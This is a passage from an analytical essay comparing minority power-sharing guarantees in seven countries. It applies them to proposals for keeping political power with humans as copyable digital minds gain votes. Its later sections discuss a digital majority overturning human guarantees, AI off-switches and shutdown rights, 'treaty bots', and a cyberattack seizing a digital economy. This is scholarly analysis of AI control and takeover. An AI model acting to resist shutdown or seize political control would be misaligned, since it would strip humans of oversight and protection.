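| Lebanon, Christians | About 1.0 (1943) | 1.21 (1975), 1.41 (2006) | −3 | Mixed; split in 1976 | Strong, mostly in the cabinet | Deal among party leaders | None by treaty; Syrian troops until 2005 | 6:5 ratio for 46 years, equal seats since the war |
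| Cyprus, Turkish Cypriots | 1.64 (1960) | About 1.7 at most (1963) | No later count; under 1 point in all | Never formed; armed groups on both sides | Very strong | No lawful way for the core articles | Greece, Turkey and Britain | Stopped working after 40 months |
| Fiji, indigenous Fijians | 1.00 (1970) | 0.92 (1986), 0.88 (2007) | +2 before the first coup, +5 after | Almost all indigenous | Over land and custom | Large majority in parliament | None | Coups; reserved seats abolished in 2013 |
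| New Zealand, Māori | 0.27 (1867) | About 1 (1900), 0.27 (2026) | −6 until 1890, rising later | The state's; no Māori force | None | Ordinary majority | None | 159 years; a formula replaced the fixed number in 1993 |
| South Tyrol, Italian speakers | 1 by formula | 1 by formula | −2 until 2011 | Italy's | Weak | Recalculated at each count | Austria monitored the settlement | About 50 years |
| Bosnia, Croats | 1.92 (on 1991 figures) | 2.16 (2013) | −1 | Joint since 2006 | Very strong | Consent of all three peoples | High Representative; peacekeepers from 1995 | 31 years, with frequent deadlock |
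| Burundi, Tutsi | 2.86 in the lower house (2005) | Unknown | Unknown | Half Tutsi by law | Ended in 2018 | Ruling party, with a Senate review | Mediators in 2000, none now | 21 years, with much less force |

New Zealand's 2026 ratio covers only the reserved seats, and counting all Māori members would make it about 1.4. Fiji's 2007 figure covers only the communal seats in the 1997 constitution. South Tyrol's formula governs new appointments, so the current workforce may not match it.

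What counts as lasting is also open to argument. If a guarantee fails when it stops working or when someone ends it by force, Cyprus and Fiji are clear failures. Lebanon is a doubtful case, because its Christians lost their extra seats after a civil war but kept half the chamber. New Zealand replaced its fixed number of seats without ending the guarantee, so it counts as a failure only if any change to the number does. That definition would group a peaceful reform with a coup.

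Seven cases cannot settle a contest among five explanations. They can show which ones fail on cases where they ought to work.

### The size and speed of the mismatch

The size of the gap between seats and population does not appear to decide whether a guarantee lasts. The guarantees in Burundi and Bosnia started further from proportionality than the quota in Cyprus, and both are still in force. Fiji's indigenous seats matched the population almost exactly in 1970, but 17 years later soldiers overthrew the government that the system had produced. Lebanon's ratio of seat share to population share is higher now than when its civil war began.

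The gap between a group's share of seats and its share of the population has influenced what people demand when they renegotiate more than it has influenced whether the guarantee lasts. Lebanon gave Muslims and Christians equal seats, and New Zealand adopted a formula for the number of Māori seats, both in response to complaints about numbers. But an unfair share can last a very long time if the people it disadvantages have no good way to end it or lose too little to try.

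The speed of population change doesn't explain whether a guarantee lasts either. Judging by the average population per seat, the Māori share of New Zealand's population fell from about 19 per cent in 1867 to about 6 per cent in 1890, or nearly six points a decade. The Māori seats survived, although this was roughly twice as fast as the fall in the Christian share of Lebanon's population. In Fiji, the largest shift came after the first coup, partly because the coup drove people out, so that shift could not have caused the coup.

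One episode in New Zealand looks more like the model of shifting power, but it happened before the guarantee existed. Māori fell from about 64 per cent of the population in 1853 to 19 per cent in 1867, and the wars of the 1860s took place within those years. Many Māori were defending land and authority that settlers were already taking, so they had reason to fight whatever they expected to happen later. Still, this was a large and rapid change in the balance of strength, which neither Lebanon nor Fiji experienced through population change alone.

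Toft's finding about speed may be right as an average across many countries. But the cases suggest that where a constitution fixes the seats, the sudden changes come from events other than population change. Palestinian fighters moved their headquarters to Beirut within about a year. Fiji's 1987 election gave power within a few days to a coalition that indigenous nationalists feared and the army could remove. A fixed quota can also slow the effect of population change, because a community that becomes a majority of voters can't use that to win a majority of seats.

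### Who has the weapons

Control of armed force separates the cases better. In Cyprus, Fiji and Lebanon, the government did not reliably control the people with weapons. Cyprus never formed its army, Fiji's commanders acted against the cabinet, and Lebanon's army could not restrain militias and foreign fighters. In New Zealand and South Tyrol, one state has controlled the armed forces for as long as the guarantee has existed and has not used them to end it.

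Bosnia and Burundi show two other ways of reducing the danger. In Bosnia, peacekeepers separated the wartime armies until the country merged them, and an international official can still overrule local politicians. Burundi put equal numbers of Hutu and Tutsi in one army, so neither group could easily use the whole army against the other. In the failed coup of 2015, a Hutu general tried to overthrow a Hutu president.

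Statistical evidence also supports this. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) estimates the military strength of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012 and compares it with their political power. Groups whose military strength and political power differed widely were about 30 per cent more likely to fight the government than similar groups whose strength and power matched. Small mismatches made little difference. The paper compares groups within the same country and year, but does not claim to show cause and effect.

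Unlike the representation ratio, which compares a group's political share with its numbers, their measure compares that share with the group's ability to win a war. A group with 30 per cent of the people and 30 per cent of the seats may still have a strong incentive to fight if it has most of the guns. Indigenous Fijians in 1987 fit this description quite well. Their seats were close to proportional, but the new government answered mainly to other voters, and the army was still almost entirely Indigenous Fijian.

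This explanation has limits too. Whoever controls the army may want something other than power for their own community, as Bainimarama did in 2006. People also arm themselves because they already expect a settlement to fail, so the spread of weapons may be a symptom of its weakness as well as a cause. And the New Zealand state could have abolished the Māori seats without soldiers, so its control of the army cannot explain why it kept them.

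### Locked constitutions

A guarantee can last even when it is very hard to change lawfully. Bosnia's constitution is almost as hard to change as Cyprus's was, and Bosnian politicians have complained about it for three decades without overthrowing it. Cyprus does seem to support the idea that a guarantee breaks because nobody can lawfully change it. Makarios had no legal way to make his thirteen amendments, and the state collapsed within weeks of his proposing them. New Zealand's seats have had the least legal protection of any guarantee in the table and have lasted longest.

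Fiji is more direct evidence against the explanation. In 1997 parliament lawfully replaced a constitution that many people thought unfair, yet another coup followed three years later. Speight's supporters objected to who had won the election, and an easier amendment rule would have helped them only if they could also have won the vote.

A constitution that is hard to amend makes complaints about a quota harder to resolve. New Zealand could correct the number of Māori seats with an ordinary law, while people in Bosnia have been taking the same kind of complaint to the European Court of Human Rights for more than 15 years. If the people who want a change also control enough force to ignore the law, being unable to amend it gives them a reason to do so. Bosnia's politicians have had to consider how the High Representative and foreign peacekeepers would respond. Cyprus had three foreign guarantors,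 but two of them backed opposite sides.

### How much the guarantee stops others from governing

Some guarantees take posts from other groups, and some also stop those groups from governing. Cyprus had both kinds, a quota and vetoes, and the vetoes did far more damage. By contrast, New Zealand's seven Māori seats cannot block a law, and South Tyrol's job quota leaves the provincial government free to govern. In Fiji, clan ownership of land left any party free to form a government, and it outlasted every reserved seat and three constitutions.

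Burundi also fits this pattern. In 2018 the ruling party ended the Tutsi veto over ordinary laws but kept the ethnic shares, which it had much less reason to abolish once they no longer let Tutsi legislators block those laws.

Bosnia is the clearest exception, since its constitution has survived despite very strong vetoes. The High Representative's power to bypass some blockages probably explains much of that survival. Lebanon is a partial exception. Its cabinet has often been paralysed since 1989, yet no party has been strong enough to impose a different system on the others.

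Obstruction also cannot explain Fiji's coups of 1987 and 2000. The guarantee blocked too little to satisfy indigenous nationalists, who wanted permanent control of the government. That would have required a majority of seats, held by members who stayed united.

A community therefore cannot secure its guarantee simply by asking for less. According to *The 'Uncle Tom' dilemma* (Fraenkel, 2020), minority parties that join a shared cabinet without a veto tend to be outvoted by the majority, deliver little, and start to look like collaborators to their own voters. Fraenkel's examples include Fiji and Bosnia. Māori voters have partly avoided this problem because they can replace the members who hold their reserved seats, whichever party governs.

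## Proposals to keep political power with biological humans

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, so it can be copied. It might be an artificial intelligence (AI) with experiences and interests of its own, or a human brain reproduced in software. Nobody knows whether any exist yet. If digital minds come to have as good a claim to vote as humans do, they could outnumber humans far faster than one community has outgrown another in Lebanon or Fiji.

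### Equal votes and cheap copies

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that if digital minds matter morally as much as humans, ordinary democratic principles would give them equal votes and equal access to state support. But anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, and manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as the minds earn more than they cost. A few digital minds could become a huge majority within a fraction of a human lifetime, and equal votes would give that majority control of welfare payments and property law.

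Suppose the state also pays everyone the same basic income, and the digital minds are not hostile to humans. As the number of recipients grows, the payment still falls below what a human needs to live on, though it may be enough for a digital mind. Spending the money to sustain the most life would be worse for humans, because a sum that keeps one human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

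*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that if a factory can produce loyal voters for any side, a democracy has to change its rule of equal votes or control the creation of new minds. Parts of the argument are older. The economist Robin Hanson had described an economy of copied human minds and argued that machine labour could push wages below what humans need. Shulman and Bostrom also refer to a 2015 article by the legal scholar Ryan Calo on the political side of the problem.

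*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, finds the welfare argument hasty. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call that unfair. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more to survive. This is a good answer on basic income but not on votes, since a digital majority could repeal the higher payment.

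### What yearly doubling would do

Suppose there are eight billion humans and ten million digital minds, and a constitution gives each group half the seats in parliament. The human population stays the same, while the digital one doubles every year. Humans outnumber digital minds 800 to 1 at the start, so the two populations are equal after about 9.6 years (log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6).

| Years | Digital minds | Humans' share of population | Humans' representation ratio | One human's weight relative to one digital mind |
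|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 99.9% | 0.50 | 1/800 |
| 10 | 10.2 billion | 43.9% | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 41 billion | 16.3% | 3.06 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 328 billion | 2.4% | 21 | 41 |
| 20 | 10.5 trillion | 0.08% | 656 | 1,311 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Even at 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses, 10.5 trillion minds would need roughly ten times the energy humanity now consumes. Growth would probably slow long before then.

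Parity would at first greatly over-represent the digital minds, giving them half the seats for about 0.1 per cent of the population. Humans would be more likely to agree to a guarantee that they will always have at least half the seats, which would begin to matter only in the tenth year. After that, the imbalance between seats and population would grow quickly. Humans in this example would fall from half the population to 35 per cent in about eleven months, whereas Lebanon's Christians took about 46 years to fall from half of registered citizens to 35 per cent, assuming a constant gap in growth rates.

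Tutsi have a representation ratio of about 3.6 in Burundi's Senate, and humans would pass that ratio soon after the twelfth year. The highest ratio in any of the country cases is about 16, for Europeans in Fiji's colonial council, and humans would pass it before the end of the fifteenth year. None of the country cases provides evidence about a ratio of 656.

### Votes for humans only

The simplest rule is to give digital minds no votes. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that at least four US states already prohibit legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah. Utah's act, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting AI the legal rights of an individual or a company, and defines a human being as a member of the species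 Homo sapiens. Tennessee followed in April 2026, after its House approved a bill 93 to 2 and its Senate 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

The sponsors' reasons vary. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions an attempt in Wyoming to run an AI system for public office. An Idaho legislator, quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, did not want children "to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. His bill passed the Oklahoma House 94 to 2 but had not become law by June, when HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that he might bring back some of his ideas. A Kentucky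 legislator announced a similar bill in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost objects that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. Rost would accept a ban on AI personhood that lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it. The existing laws are less permanent than this criticism implies, because they are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal if human voters and their representatives no longer want them.

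One argument for such a rule is that AI systems have no political claim. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can grant or deny rights. Hoel and Aguirre think current neural networks probably lack consciousness, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. They also think that even a conscious system might lack the single, lasting self that personhood requires, especially as AI systems increasingly work in swarms. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that it would be wrong to refuse personhood merely because a system runs on silicon.

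Others are more concerned about who would benefit from AI rights. Move to Amend (2026), an American campaign against constitutional rights for corporations, calls AI an instrument of its corporate owners and concludes that giving it rights would expand their power. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) gives an example of a company using rights this way. The chatbot company Character.AI asked a court to dismiss a suit over a fourteen-year-old's suicide, arguing partly that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge did not accept the argument.

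If AI systems have no interests, they cannot be a wronged majority, however many there are. But most of this argument concerns current systems. It is much weaker when applied to an accurate copy of a human brain, which would remember voting in the last election and presumably expect to vote in the next.

A few scholars would not exclude AI in advance. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks under which conditions AI should have voting power, and considers whether it might handle more information than human voters, avoid some of their biases or represent future generations. These abilities would be reasons to use AI in government whether or not it has interests of its own.

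Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for granting AI some rights whether or not it is conscious. In their view, current law leaves humans and highly capable AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, although both would be better off at peace. Giving AI certain rights could reduce the danger by changing what each side gains from peace. Those rights need not include a vote, so their argument is compatible with an all-human electorate.

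### Whether this resembles racial privilege

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with the same moral status would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They want anyone who proposes a special privilege for humans to first examine how people once used similar claims about who deserved priority to defend the oppression of other humans.

They offer several replies but admit most are incomplete. Digital minds could differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and beings with different needs may be owed different things. But that does not justify mistreating a close copy of a human mind, or a digital mind whose needs are greater than a human's. States also spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, which suggests that people may favour members of their own community. However, a digital colleague or assistant might belong to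 that community more fully than a human stranger abroad.

Supporters of these proposals can best defend a rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans who had the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably limit births. If people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most clones. A rule against gaining votes by copying passes this test because it would apply to humans too.

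However, that argument supports a weaker restriction than limiting the vote to humans. A digital mind that had never copied itself would still have a full vote, and a human who moved into software and made a thousand copies would not gain a thousand votes.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The Arb Research commentary calls the name misleading, because someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny rights to all digital minds. The principle therefore cannot settle the dispute with people who think machines have no claim at all.

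Equal status would not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made through illegal mass-replication might have less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them. But this would penalise the copies for something their makers did.

### A human half or a human veto

The country cases suggest reserving seats for humans or giving them a community veto, though neither paper proposes either. Guaranteeing humans half of the seats would let them block any ordinary law if they voted together. This would protect them against a hostile majority, but it could also cause the kind of deadlock that left Cyprus without tax laws if the majority had pressing needs.

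A veto limited to a few subjects would obstruct less than a general veto. Fiji's chiefs could block changes to laws on indigenous land and custom but not the budget. Humans might ask for a veto over laws on their property, their physical safety and the creation of new minds. But limits on creating minds would be one of the digital majority's main complaints, so even this short list would cover a central dispute.

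Human voters would also be very slow compared with digital minds, which Shulman and Bostrom think could run thousands of times faster than human brains. To a mind running a thousand times faster, a six-week referendum campaign would feel like about 115 years.

### Sharing votes and limiting copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share a single vote with them, so copying would add no voting power. A second table compares this rule with the others, 20 years into the same example. For vote-sharing, it assumes that each of the ten million original digital minds had one vote.

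| Rule | Humans' share of voting power | One human's weight relative to one digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, yearly doubling | 0.08% | 1 |
| Equal votes, digital population growing 3% a year | 99.8% | 1 |
| Half the seats for humans | 50% | 1,311 |
| One vote shared among copies | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| Votes for humans only | 100% | Digital minds have none |

Vote-sharing leaves a digital mind with far less influence than reserving half the seats for humans would, even though it sounds moderate. The argument for it is that an original mind and all its copies together keep the influence the original started with. That may not persuade a copy that has lived separately for ten years and disagrees with the original.

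The rule is also easy to evade if it applies only to exact duplicates. A company could make a million slightly different minds with the same political loyalties. Minds designed from scratch have no original voter whose vote they could share. The law could make new minds wait some years to vote, as children do, but a designer could plan for the delay and still choose how those minds would vote afterwards.

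Limiting the number of copies of digital minds avoids the need for unequal votes. If their population grew by 3 per cent a year, ten million digital minds would take about 226 years to match eight billion humans. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring permits to create new minds, or a bond large enough to support them. They add that some regulation is needed anyway, because firms and states might create minds without caring whether their lives were good.

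One objection is that comparable limits on human births would violate reproductive liberty. Enforcement would also be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor privately owned computers, perhaps using digital inspectors that report crimes and then discard their other memories of the search. Countries with strict limits might also fall behind those without them, so Bostrom and Shulman prefer governments to act together, but that requires rivals to agree before any of them gains a large advantage.

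### A share of the wealth

Humans could instead give up control of government and keep a fixed share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently, and a compromise that gives the digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find the compromise about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as owning everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger.

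Bostrom and Shulman repeat this comparison in the later paper, but also suggest that existing humanity should control more than 0.01 per cent, perhaps 10 per cent. They present this as a weaker claim than the one that everyone should have a fantastically good life. After 20 years of doubling, a 10 per cent share would be about 131 times humans' proportional share of resources, while a 0.01 per cent share would be only about an eighth of it.

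A share of 0.01 per cent would match everything humans own today only if total wealth had grown ten-thousandfold. The Arb Research commentary also criticises Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining how they reach 90 per cent. Presumably they assume that extra wealth matters little to people who already have plenty. But Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper that future humans might find expensive new ways to live better.

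Even so, a small share of wealth may be the easiest guarantee for a majority to tolerate, because it takes little from them and leaves them free to govern. But property depends on law, and the digital majority would write the law. Fiji's clans kept their land without reserved seats, but most of the soldiers and voters supported them. Humans who had given up political control would have no such support unless someone else enforced their claim.

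### Minds built to keep the promise

Shulman and Bostrom's main answer to this problem is for humans to create a large majority of digital minds that have good lives, want to protect humans and would give their successors the same aim. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between parties who do not trust each other. The parties might build one together and make its workings transparent. If one side is much more skilled, the less skilled side could design the bot and the other could inspect it, which would prevent the experts from hiding a flaw. This arrangement fails if the less skilled side cannot build a capable enough enforcer, and humans might well be in that position.

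A reliable enforcer would stop a community that grows stronger from going back on its promise, which no constitution has done. Foreign guarantors were supposed to do this in Cyprus, but they had interests of their own, which a treaty bot need not have. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the same technology could also enforce tyranny. A permanent settlement also fits poorly with their advice not to make too many irreversible choices early.

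Designing voters who will consent also raises an ethical objection. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children to be loyal to the existing order. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has no natural default and must choose some set of aims. A mild preference for protecting humans also might not cause a digital mind any inner conflict.

But they also warn that consent is a poor safeguard when someone has engineered it, and that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited class. Burundi's Tutsi members who owe their seats to the ruling party are a milder parallel. Digital minds could likewise have equal votes but cast them as their designers had already decided.

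### Where the country cases apply

An outvoted majority of digital minds would have the same incentives as an outvoted human majority. If digital minds want more than the guarantee gives them, they have a reason to challenge it, and that reason becomes stronger as their numbers and capabilities grow. They might accept reserving half the seats for humans while they were few and dependent on human owners, then reject it later. Horowitz describes this pattern among human majorities. Humans would therefore have the most bargaining power before they were outnumbered, when a guarantee might seem unnecessary.

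Control of force would probably matter as much as it did in Fiji. At first, humans would control the power stations, chip factories and data centres that digital minds depend on. Several prominent critics of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fear that these rights would stop humans from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could recognise an AI as a person and still permit a reversible shutdown that preserved its stored state. The law would treat permanent deletion more seriously.

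An off-switch would give its holders power outside the electoral system, much like Fiji's army. They might use it to protect humans or to serve themselves, as Bainimarama used the army in 2006. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups to jointly supervise any autonomous AI forces, partly to prevent coups. They also point out that a cyberattack could capture a digital economy without destroying the hardware. If so, the winner of a war would lose less by fighting, and in the model of shifting power, a smaller change in strength could then start a war.

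Disputes over who counts would be harder to settle than in Lebanon. An owner could start a billion copies of a digital mind the day before a census and stop them the day after. Officials would have to decide whether a paused mind was a resident, and whether two nearly identical programs were one voter or two. Lebanon's politicians argued for decades over emigrants, who could each be in only one place. Sharing votes among copies would require a register of which minds were copied from which, and people would have the same incentives to challenge it that Lebanese politicians had to challenge the lists of 1932.

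### Where the comparison fails

Designers might be able to choose the political views of digital minds before creating them, which no community in the country cases could do with its children. A digital majority might then never resent a guarantee for humans, however unequal, or might resent it from the start because someone had built it to. In either case, evidence about how human majorities react would be a poor guide.

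Owners of digital minds could also decide how fast the digital population grew. Britain came closest to this kind of control when it brought Indian labourers to Fiji, but the labourers and their descendants had their own aims. If a company could both create workers and choose their aims, giving each worker a vote might only give the company more votes. Limiting human ownership of digital minds could therefore matter as much as limiting how many there are.

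The difference in speed matters for the stability of institutions as well as for referendums. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 46 years, the time Lebanon kept its 6:5 ratio, in about 17 days. A guarantee that protected a human for 80 years would have to last 80,000 subjective years for such a mind. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need extraordinarily stable institutions, because a normal lifetime could otherwise contain too many wars and revolutions to survive. Political change might not speed up by the same factor, since building factories and power stations would still take time.

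Humans and digital minds would also have less need to share land. In Fiji, both owners and tenants lost something when the farm leases ended. Digital minds would need energy and hardware but not farmland or a mild climate. This might reduce competition over where people live, but it would also give digital minds less reason to keep humans as partners. Most of the resources a growing digital population could use are in outer space, as Bostrom and Shulman note, and no existing border or title deed divides them.
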